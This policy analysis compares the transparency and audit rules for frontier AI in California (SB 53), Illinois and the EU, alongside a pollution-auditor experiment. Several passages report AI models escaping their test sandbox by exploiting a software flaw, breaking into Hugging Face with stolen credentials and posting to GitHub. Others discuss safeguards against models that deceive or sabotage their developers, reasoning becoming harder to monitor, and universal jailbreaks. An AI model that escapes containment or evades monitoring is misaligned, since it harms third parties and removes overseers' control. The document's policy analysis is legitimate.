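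Developers may redact parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years, which would let an investigator compare the two versions.

These duties apply to redactions, however, and a summary can omit information without redacting anything. A developer that blacks out two pages of a 50-page assessment before publishing it must describe the redactions and keep the redacted text. If the developer publishes a two-page summary instead, SB 53 doesn't expressly require it to describe or keep what the summary omits.

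Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold for a large developer, the maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalties apply only to large developers, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller ones.

Employees may be a stronger check because some of them have seen the full record. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General. It also requires large developers to let them raise concerns anonymously within the company. A tester who knew a summary had left out four bad results could report the omission before any outsider suspected it.

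### Internal use and the earlier drafts

Developers often use a model themselves before they release it, and some models never leave the company. SB 53 requires a large developer to send summaries of its assessments of the risks from this internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates to the office. The public can't obtain the summaries through a records request, and only officials with a specific need to know may read them.

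The state therefore receives a summary too, not the full assessment. The law requires the office to review safety incident reports but not the summaries of internal risks. The California Legislature justified the secrecy by finding that these documents may contain information that could threaten public safety. That finding doesn't explain why the state shouldn't see the full assessment.

Earlier versions of the bill went further. The Assembly committee lists changes that legislators made to address opponents' concerns:

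| Subject | Earlier version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Assessments of internal use | Public disclosure | Confidential summaries for the state |
| False or misleading statements | Ban without a good-faith exception | Ban with the exception |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue that makes a developer large | $100 million | $500 million |
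| Some types of safety incident | Reportable without harm | Reportable only if they cause harm |

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* concludes that the final law provides only "disclosure of intentions", not proof that developers comply. This understates the law, which also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But without an audit, the state depends on the developer's documents or staff, or on an outside group, to discover violations.

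### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The Midas Project, an outside group, alleged a breach within weeks. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The group argued that this rating required safeguards against misalignment, in case the model deceived its developers or sabotaged their work, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, which it defines as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

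The dispute turns on a few passages in the two documents:

| Document and passage | What it states |
|---|---|
| Framework: safeguards for High cybersecurity capability | Require safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" |
| Framework: risks of High cybersecurity capability | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that can bypass technical safeguards could undermine OpenAI's control of all other risks |
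| Framework: possible responses to long-range autonomy | Require a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category |
| System card: note on the framework | The safeguards are needed when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |
| System card: testing | OpenAI has no robust test for long-range autonomy and relies on proxies such as TerminalBench |

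The first passage is the Midas Project's best evidence. It limits the safeguards to large-scale internal deployment but doesn't mention autonomy, which OpenAI could easily have added as a second condition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong from before the dispute, gives the same interpretation but qualifies it with "probably". *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, also thought the wording was clear.

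Second, The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks without help. The group added that if the wording really was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

OpenAI's reading also has support in the framework. The cybersecurity row lists two risks and mentions misalignment only in the second, which depends on long-range autonomy. A safeguard makes little sense against a risk the model can't pose. A model might be able to break into a computer when asked but be unable to plan and complete an escape on its own. OpenAI also gave the High rating as a precaution, without definitive evidence, because it couldn't rule out that level of capability. Its spokesperson told Nolan that the model had completed the full testing process, and that proxy tests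 and internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had found no long-range autonomy.

The framework also lists claims that OpenAI can make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient, including that the model lacks autonomous capability. This supports OpenAI's view that a model without autonomy needs fewer protections. But it also suggests that OpenAI should make that case in a safeguards report for the Safety Advisory Group to assess, instead of using it to argue that no report is needed. OpenAI writes in the system card that its monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for such a report, because the monitoring checks the model's actions only after they happen.

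The test results in the system card don't settle whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI writes that the simulated cyberattacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on hard hacking tasks over tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks, and it sometimes gave up or asked for hints. OpenAI's definition also requires more than working for a long time.

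OpenAI handled its uncertainty about the two abilities differently. It assumed the model had High cybersecurity capability because it couldn't rule that out. It also couldn't firmly rule out long-range autonomy, since it had no robust test, but it assumed the model fell short. The first assumption led to safeguards against misuse by customers, while the second let OpenAI avoid a requirement that its monitoring did not yet meet. The evidence for the two abilities may have differed in strength, so the different treatment doesn't establish bad faith. But readers can't check the strength of the evidence without the proxy results and the experts' reasoning, neither of which is in the card's section on autonomy.

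The Midas Project has the better argument on the wording alone, because the safeguards passage has no autonomy condition. OpenAI may still be right about what it meant. But SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements, not a failure to comply with a framework, so a judge who agreed with the Midas Project could find that OpenAI had broken the law even if the company honestly believed its own reading.

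Outsiders could have this argument only because OpenAI published a good deal. The system card discloses the ambiguous wording, the lack of a robust test and several unflattering results, including six universal jailbreaks (methods that reliably get past a safeguard). It describes its safeguards section as a "public summary" of an internal report that contains details useful to attackers. A card that said only that the model met all the framework's requirements would have given the Midas Project far less information, and might still have satisfied the duty to publish a summary. This may give developers a reason to disclose less in future.

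In February, the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It is unclear whether the office has since looked into GPT-5.3-Codex. The Attorney General has sued OpenAI, but over a different event.

### The July 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports, from OpenAI's account, that the models found a previously unknown flaw in this service and used it to reach the internet. They concluded that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might have the test answers, and broke into its systems using stolen credentials and other methods.

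Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI later said its models were responsible. OpenAI also disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law defines four kinds, and the Hugging Face attack fits them poorly:

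| Critical safety incident | Did the attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, causing death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No known harm on that scale |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but no injuries are known |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit this | Debatable |

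The law's reporting exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI's test measured hacking, so KQED reads the exclusion too broadly when it says the law expressly excludes this kind of test. KQED also concludes that the law did not require a report. However, OpenAI might have had to report the attack, even though nobody was hurt, if exploiting a software flaw to leave a sandbox is a "deceptive technique" against the developer and if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

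An incident report would not have informed the public, because SB 53 exempts these reports from records requests. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on incidents, but it will combine the details and omit the companies' names. A public risk summary might not have covered the event either, because developers don't have to publish one until they release a model, and at least one of the models involved was unreleased. OpenAI's summaries of internal risks might have described the danger, but they are confidential.

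OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers that have publicly disclosed containment failures, according to KQED. Other companies may have had no failures, missed them or chosen not to disclose them. As with New York's missing hiring audits, outsiders can't infer the reason from the lack of disclosure.

The California Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September 2026 as part of an investigation into the attack (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company in November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by assuring it that the company ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that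 its models had already escaped. The lawsuit also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

OpenAI can contest these allegations in court. The front page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, not SB 53. Claims under the unfair competition law can rest on breaches of other laws, so SB 53 could still play a role. But the Attorney General could use the state's general laws to challenge OpenAI's statements about safety whether or not the incident was reportable.

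### Calls to strengthen the law

In August 2026, a month after the attack, OpenAI asked California to add to SB 53, a bill it had lobbied against the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI wanted stronger security requirements throughout development and wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or reading confidential information.

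Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would find compliance harder to afford. OpenAI warned in 2025 that compliance costs would burden young companies more than large ones. Kimura also thought the rules' protections might be necessary. Most start-ups would avoid the cost if legislators kept the $500 million revenue threshold for the new duties.

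OpenAI's proposals respond to what went wrong in July. Better monitoring might have caught the models before Hugging Face did, and would leave a record for investigators. But the proposals Quiroz-Gutierrez describes cover how developers build their models, not what they put in their public summaries, so a developer could monitor every test closely and still choose which results to publish.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, according to Gallagher. It gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

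## The European Union: a full report for the regulator and a summary for the public

The European Union's Code of Practice gives the regulator more than the summaries that California's officials receive. Developers that sign it send a detailed report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, and publish a shorter version. In theory, leaving bad results out of the public version is riskier for a developer if the regulator has already seen them.

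### The two documents

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the two levels of reporting in the chapter on safety and security. The chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced ones. Their developers commit to the following:

| Subject | Model report for the AI Office | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
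| Test results | All results relevant to understanding systemic risks, with the methods, scoring, elicitation and any human comparison | A high-level description of the results of the risk assessment |
| Examples of the model's answers | At least five random samples from each relevant test, and more on request | Not required |
| Reasons for release | A detailed justification, with safety margins and the conditions under which it would no longer hold | Not required |
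| Safeguards | A description of each safeguard and its limitations | A high-level description |
| Permitted removals | Only what national security law requires | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
| Deadline | When the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts an interim report | None stated |

The model report covers many of the choices that a developer can leave out of a short summary. In the earlier virus test, where truthful scores ranged from 18% to 75%, the developer would have to explain how it elicited the model's abilities and how the scores differed between versions and settings.

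The random samples help the AI Office interpret a result, but five are too few to check a rate. If a model gives dangerous help in 10% of its answers, five random answers would include no dangerous ones 59% of the time (0.9⁵ = 0.59), while 50 would include none only 0.5% of the time. The AI Office also has to trust the developer to pick the samples at random.

The developer still decides which results are relevant. The AI Office can ask for more, because signatories must track their key decisions and, for at least ten years, keep detailed descriptions of all the evaluations they conducted under the chapter. An exploratory test that a developer ran for other reasons might not appear in either record.

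### When the public gets a summary

Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, a developer publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The measure doesn't specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so the developer decides first. A developer doesn't need to publish a summary for a "similarly safe or safer" model, meaning one it can show is at least as safe as a reference model that meets the Code's safety criteria. The developer has to justify this comparison to the AI Office but not to the public.

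Outsiders who find no summary therefore can't tell whether the developer broke its commitment, considered publication unnecessary or used the exemption. This resembles null compliance in New York, except that the AI Office should have enough information to tell these cases apart. The Code also doesn't require the public summary to describe what the developer removed, whereas SB 53 requires developers to describe their redactions.

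Developers don't appear to publish documents labelled as Measure 10.2 summaries, but the Code doesn't require a label, so a system card could serve as one. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI outlined how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code.

OpenAI's system card for its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra is one public document that could fill this role. Martino Lena (2026) examines two of its disclosures in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*. The first is that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested the model's capabilities. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 30 and refuses 40. It scores 30% if refusals count as failures, 50% if they are left out and 70% if they count as successes. OpenAI's choice is the cautious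 one because it risks overstating a dangerous ability rather than missing it.

Second, OpenAI disclosed that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It released the model anyway, treating its alignment as the main safeguard, and wrote that it would not accept a further loss of monitorability.

Martino Lena considers such decisions defensible but objects that the card doesn't distinguish them from technical choices. Even so, the card gives readers much more to argue about than a "high-level description" would have to. A developer could publish far less than OpenAI did and probably still satisfy Measure 10.2.

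### What signing means

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 28 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). None of the large Chinese developers is on the list.

The EU's AI Act binds these companies whether or not they sign the Code. Signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply and reduces their paperwork. Those that don't sign have to rely on other evidence, such as independent evaluations and an analysis of where their practices differ from the Code.

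Sources disagree about how much legal protection this offers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that a developer complies with the Act if it follows the Code. But the Code says that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. It is safer to rely on the Code's wording, which leaves the AI Office free to investigate a signatory.

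The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but not to publish a summary of their safety tests. The commitment to publish one comes from Measure 10.2 of the Code. The measure is therefore not strictly a summary mandate, although it leaves developers with choices similar to those they would have under one.

### The AI Office's powers and first requests

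The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3% is €300 million, while California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

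Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety and security. The questions covered how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. She didn't name the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

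In November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards.

### Does the full report discipline the summary?

In the earlier example of a developer that ran ten tests for biological weapons risk and published only the six reassuring results, the model report would list all ten. The AI Office could spot the omission by comparing the summary with the full report. Journalists and researchers would see only the summary and wouldn't know whether the AI Office had compared the two.

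It is less clear what the AI Office could do next. Unlike SB 53, Measure 10.2 doesn't ban misleading statements. The AI Office could tell the developer that it was no longer following the Code, which would weaken the developer's evidence that it complies with the Act. But a fine requires a breach of the Act itself, and an incomplete public summary of safety tests may not be one. The AI Office must also keep model reports confidential, so it can't simply publish the four missing results.

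There is no public sign that the AI Office has acted on a mismatch between a full report and its public summary, or that it routinely looks for one. The safety topics Virkkunen listed in August did not include the accuracy of public summaries.

The regulator also learns from public information. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The Code's examples of what a model report might cover include reasoning becoming less readable, and OpenAI had already disclosed this problem publicly for Astra. The request suggests that the regulator still needs informative public reports, which outside experts can also read and question, even when it holds the full ones. It doesn't prove that the model reports left the problem out, since the Commission may have wanted more detail.

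Checking a summary against the full report helps only if the full report is accurate. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, points out that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including evaluation results. The AI Office has the power to run its own evaluations, which would be a stronger check than comparing two documents by the same developer.

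Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office also draw up a public list of the points in a model's development where developers have to make value judgements, such as how to count refusals. Developers would then have to disclose and explain each decision, though they could still decide as they liked. This would make developers easier to compare, but only if they gave specific answers. Another part of the AI Act offers evidence about how they respond to an official form.

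### The official form for training data

The AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train it. Unlike Measure 10.2, this is a legal duty with an official template. The summary covers training data, not evaluations, and is meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights.

The duty took effect in August 2025, but providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. It applies to open-source models too, and a company that substantially modifies someone else's model reports only on the data it used for the modification, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

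*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template as a six-page form with three parts. In the first, the developer identifies itself and the model and gives the type and size of the training data. In the second, it describes the data's sources, including public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, users' data and AI-generated data. In the third, it explains how it respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal content.

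Developers must use the template's headings and publish their answers by the time the model goes on the EU market, both on their own website and wherever they distribute the model, as Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template* explains. The shared headings let a reader compare two developers' answers to the same question and see when one of them left a field blank.

But the template doesn't require much precision. Open Future, an advocacy group that had proposed its own design, criticises the AI Office in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* for accepting broad size ranges instead of exact figures. The template also requires less detail about licensed data. Developers must list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, though MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of that requirement.

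The AI Office checks whether developers have filled in the form correctly, but not whether they used a particular book or article, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*. A developer could therefore omit a source with little risk of this check catching it.

### How developers filled in the form

At first, most large developers did not publish the form. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* complained in December 2025 that major developers were releasing models without meeting even the template's reduced standard. Google's documentation for Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave only a general description of the kinds of data used. By January 12, 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found five summaries, four from smaller or open-source developers and one from Microsoft for its Phi model.

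The numbers rose sharply around the start of enforcement. On August 7, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin reported 39 summaries, and 20 models that it thought should have had one but didn't, in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It had graded 38 of the 39 summaries. By early December, the lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 missing ones.

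The timing suggests that enforcement mattered more than the legal duty alone. Some of the later increase may come from new models and the lab's continued search. In August, the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but by December it also had summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

A missing summary doesn't prove a breach, because one summary can cover several models and outsiders can't always tell which models count as separate. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is only a modest modification of Luna, the law may not require a second summary. Still, the lab could name the models it thought lacked summaries because developers announce their releases. Researchers in New York couldn't do the same for employers, which don't announce what hiring software they use.

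In *Development of a Quality Assessment Framework*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) grade a summary by answering up to 242 questions about it, each weighted from 1 to 25 by importance. The transparency grade combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and the usefulness grade combines accessibility and ease of understanding. Each grade depends on the percentage of available points the summary earns.

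In August, most summaries got a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. The grades of the 64 summaries assessed by December were similar:

| Grade | Percentage of points | Summaries: transparency | Summaries: usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or A+ | 90 or more | 6 | 7 |
| B or B+ | 75 to 89 | 9 | 4 |
| C or C+ | 50 to 74 | 46 | 26 |
| D or D+ | 25 to 49 | 3 | 26 |
| F | Below 25 | 0 | 1 |

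No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI scored above a C+ on either measure. The highest grades went mostly to smaller or open developers, such as France's Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. These results make it hard to argue that large companies can't afford to complete the form. But small open developers may have less to lose by being specific, especially if they use openly licensed data.

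The researchers chose the weights themselves, so another team might assign different grades. The grades measure how fully and clearly developers answered, and the researchers assume that answers are correct unless the summary contradicts itself. A developer could therefore get a good grade for a detailed but false answer, while one that left the field blank would lose points.

### What developers left out

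The AI Accountability Lab reports that, as of August, no developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most developers said they used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but didn't name the version, so website owners couldn't check whether their pages were in it. Mistral did not name its web crawler, and without the name a website owner can't block that crawler specifically.

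Some answers were too vague to commit the developer to anything. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, which would be true whether or not it used one. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments, but the lab found nothing in Anthropic's summary about which sites the company had scraped.

Google used one document for a whole family of models, even though the models differed significantly. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models in the same family, and these often revealed important differences. The documents were also hard to find. OpenAI put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act instead of with its model documentation, and the lab found some other companies' pages only by accident. Maynard, who has collected the summaries on his blog, points out that there is no official registry.

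The lab concludes that most developers are trying to "box-tick" their way out of the duty. The omissions are evidence of poor compliance, but they don't prove that developers share a motive. Developers may believe that the law doesn't require more, since the AI Act calls for a summary that is comprehensive in scope "instead of technically detailed". They may also fear lawsuits. The Law Society of Ireland warns that disclosing training sources could expose developers to legal claims. New York employers with poor audit results face a similar risk.

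*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that even a fully completed form would not reveal the practices, standards and reasons behind a dataset.

The Commission has responded to the gaps by asking more than 30 AI companies how they comply with the EU's copyright rules, Virkkunen told Euractiv. The companies included developers that had not published the form or had ignored informal requests. A company that fails to answer can receive a second request and then a fine. The lab has shared its findings with the AI Office.

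### What this suggests about safety summaries

Nobody has graded developers' public safety summaries against their confidential model reports, so the closest measured evidence is on training-data summaries. Many of the same companies write both kinds of summary, and the same regulator oversees them. But developers may report their evaluations more fully than their training data, because even an alarming test result can help promote a model, while naming a scraped website is more likely to lead to a lawsuit.

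The form made gaps easy to find but did not ensure that developers filled them. A template for safety summaries could likewise have fields for the number of attempts, the version tested and any results left out. Readers would notice a blank field, but the AI Office would still have to reject vague answers.

Training data also offers a partial test of whether public summaries improve when a regulator can see a fuller record. The Code's transparency chapter requires signatories to give the AI Office more detailed documentation on request, including the source, type and volume of their data (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI still did not publicly name the sites they had crawled. The August count came only five days after the AI Office gained the power to enforce such requests, so it is an early test. But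 OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra later got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, the same grades as its summary for the older GPT-5.2.

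## Independent auditors: can someone who sees the full record vouch for the summary

The EU's AI Office can check a developer's public summary against its full report. An independent auditor could do the same and publish the result. So far, most outside reviewers of AI developers have examined other questions.

### Three kinds of outside check

An outsider can retest a system, check whether the developer followed its own safety framework, or check whether the public summary fairly represents the full record of tests. In the earlier example, a developer ran ten tests for biological weapons risk and published only the six on which its model stayed below the threshold. An evaluator who repeats those six tests will get similar results. A reviewer who checks the developer against its safety framework may find that it ran every test and added every safeguard it had promised. Both could give the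 developer a good report without noticing the four missing results.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which checks whether a developer follows its safety framework, from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework is good enough to control the risks. A developer can pass a compliance review with a framework that requires very little.

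To vouch for a summary, an auditor needs a list of every test the developer ran, including exploratory and abandoned ones, with the model version, settings and number of attempts. The developer could leave tests off this list too, so the auditor should check it against computer logs. Suppose the logs show 20 test runs and the developer's list omits four of them. An auditor who picks five runs at random from the logs and looks for them on the list has a 72% chance of finding at least one omission. With ten runs, the chance is 96%. Logs can also be incomplete, which is a reason to interview the people who ran the tests.

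The auditor also needs the unredacted report and the right to publish a disagreement. Without that right, an auditor who objects to a summary can only complain privately or resign, and readers don't learn of the objection. An objection needn't reveal anything dangerous. For example, the auditor could say that the summary omits four tests on which the model exceeded the threshold, which would be very useful to readers but would hardly help an attacker.

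### An experiment with pollution auditors

An auditor who sees the full record may still not report it honestly if they depend on the firm for work, as New York's hiring auditors do. The strongest evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran there with the state's pollution regulator.

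Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent the results to the regulator. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost around 40,000. They concluded that auditors often hadn't taken all the measurements.

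The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. About half, chosen at random, moved to a new system with four features:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
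- In the second year, the researchers paid for accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated measurements at some of these plants as well, which allowed the researchers to compare the two systems:

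| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

In Gujarat, the new auditing system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, 73% of auditors' readings for airborne particles were just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it. Only 19% of the repeat measurements fell in that range, and 59% were above the limit. The repeat measurements ruled out innocent explanations for the cluster of readings just below the limit, whereas accounting researchers still dispute whether a cluster of company earnings just above zero is evidence of manipulation.

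In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the difference between the systems was not simply due to more honest people signing up for the new one.

About six months after the last audit visit, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from plants far above the limit, where the regulator imposed its harshest penalties.

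Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped when they began to be paid for accuracy, which is weaker evidence that those payments helped. Around 30% of plants filed no audit in a typical year, and the new system made no significant difference to this.

Gujarat's regulator approved a permanent version in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. This version included random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors.

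### How far the results apply to AI

AI developers, like the owners of the Gujarati plants, want favourable reports, and auditors who want to be rehired have a reason to provide them. But the experiment depended on conditions that AI auditing mostly lacks.

Honest teams testing the same AI model often get different scores, while teams measuring the same chimney with the same equipment can expect similar readings. A regulator that paid AI evaluators for agreeing with a repeat test might reward those who copied the standard method, even if a more inventive evaluator had found a danger that the method missed.

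Repeat checks work better for an audit of the summary, because the record of tests does not change and a second auditor can compare the same summary with the same logs. The two auditors might disagree about whether an omission matters, but they should agree on whether the developer left out four tests.

Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of auditors. Forty-two firms took part in the first year in Gujarat, but few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and some of those already work for the developers they would audit.

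Finally, Gujarat's regulator could act on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, it cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants that went on to file audits. If an AI auditor reports that a summary is misleading and nobody acts, the developer has less reason to correct it. The Gujarati auditors reported to the regulator, not the public, so the experiment did not test whether honest audits produce honest public summaries.

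### Illinois's audit law

Illinois will be the first US state to require audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, and the audits begin in 2028, according to a law firm's briefing, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Most of the rest of the law resembles California's SB 53.

The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets these rules for the audit:

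| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The developer chooses and pays |
| Independence | Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result |
| Frequency | Every year from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, if later |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents |
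| Contents of the report | Whether the developer has substantially complied, any material deviations, an assessment of internal controls, the methods used and any conflicts of interest |
| Publication | Within 30 days, the developer publishes a "high-level summary" and a redacted copy of the report |

The act's audit provision refers to the requirements of "this Section", which covers frameworks, public summaries, redactions and misleading statements. The duty to report safety incidents is in another section, so the audit may not cover it. Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the act's obligations.

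An auditor could use this mandate to check public summaries. The section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and an auditor would find it hard to tell whether a developer had obeyed that rule without comparing its summaries with its test results. But the act doesn't explicitly require that comparison or require developers to hand over a list of every test. An auditor could check only that the developer had published a summary on time. How thoroughly auditors check summaries will depend on what they consider "reasonably necessary" and on the auditing standards they adopt, which the act doesn't specify.

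The developer also writes the audit's high-level public summary and decides what to redact, under much the same rules as in California. The act gives the auditor no express right to object publicly to either. State officials can ask to see the report, but the developer may redact their copy too.

Even so, readers will get more than California offers. They will be able to compare the developer's summary of the audit with the auditor's own text, and at least see when a page has been heavily redacted. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have an audit and publishing a misleading statement.

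The act prevents an audit's result from affecting this year's fee but, unlike Gujarat's system, does not prevent it from affecting next year's contract. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the work for another four years. An unfavourable report would not reduce the current fee, but it would put $8 million of future income at risk. The act does not provide for auditors to be assigned at random or for anyone to repeat part of their work.

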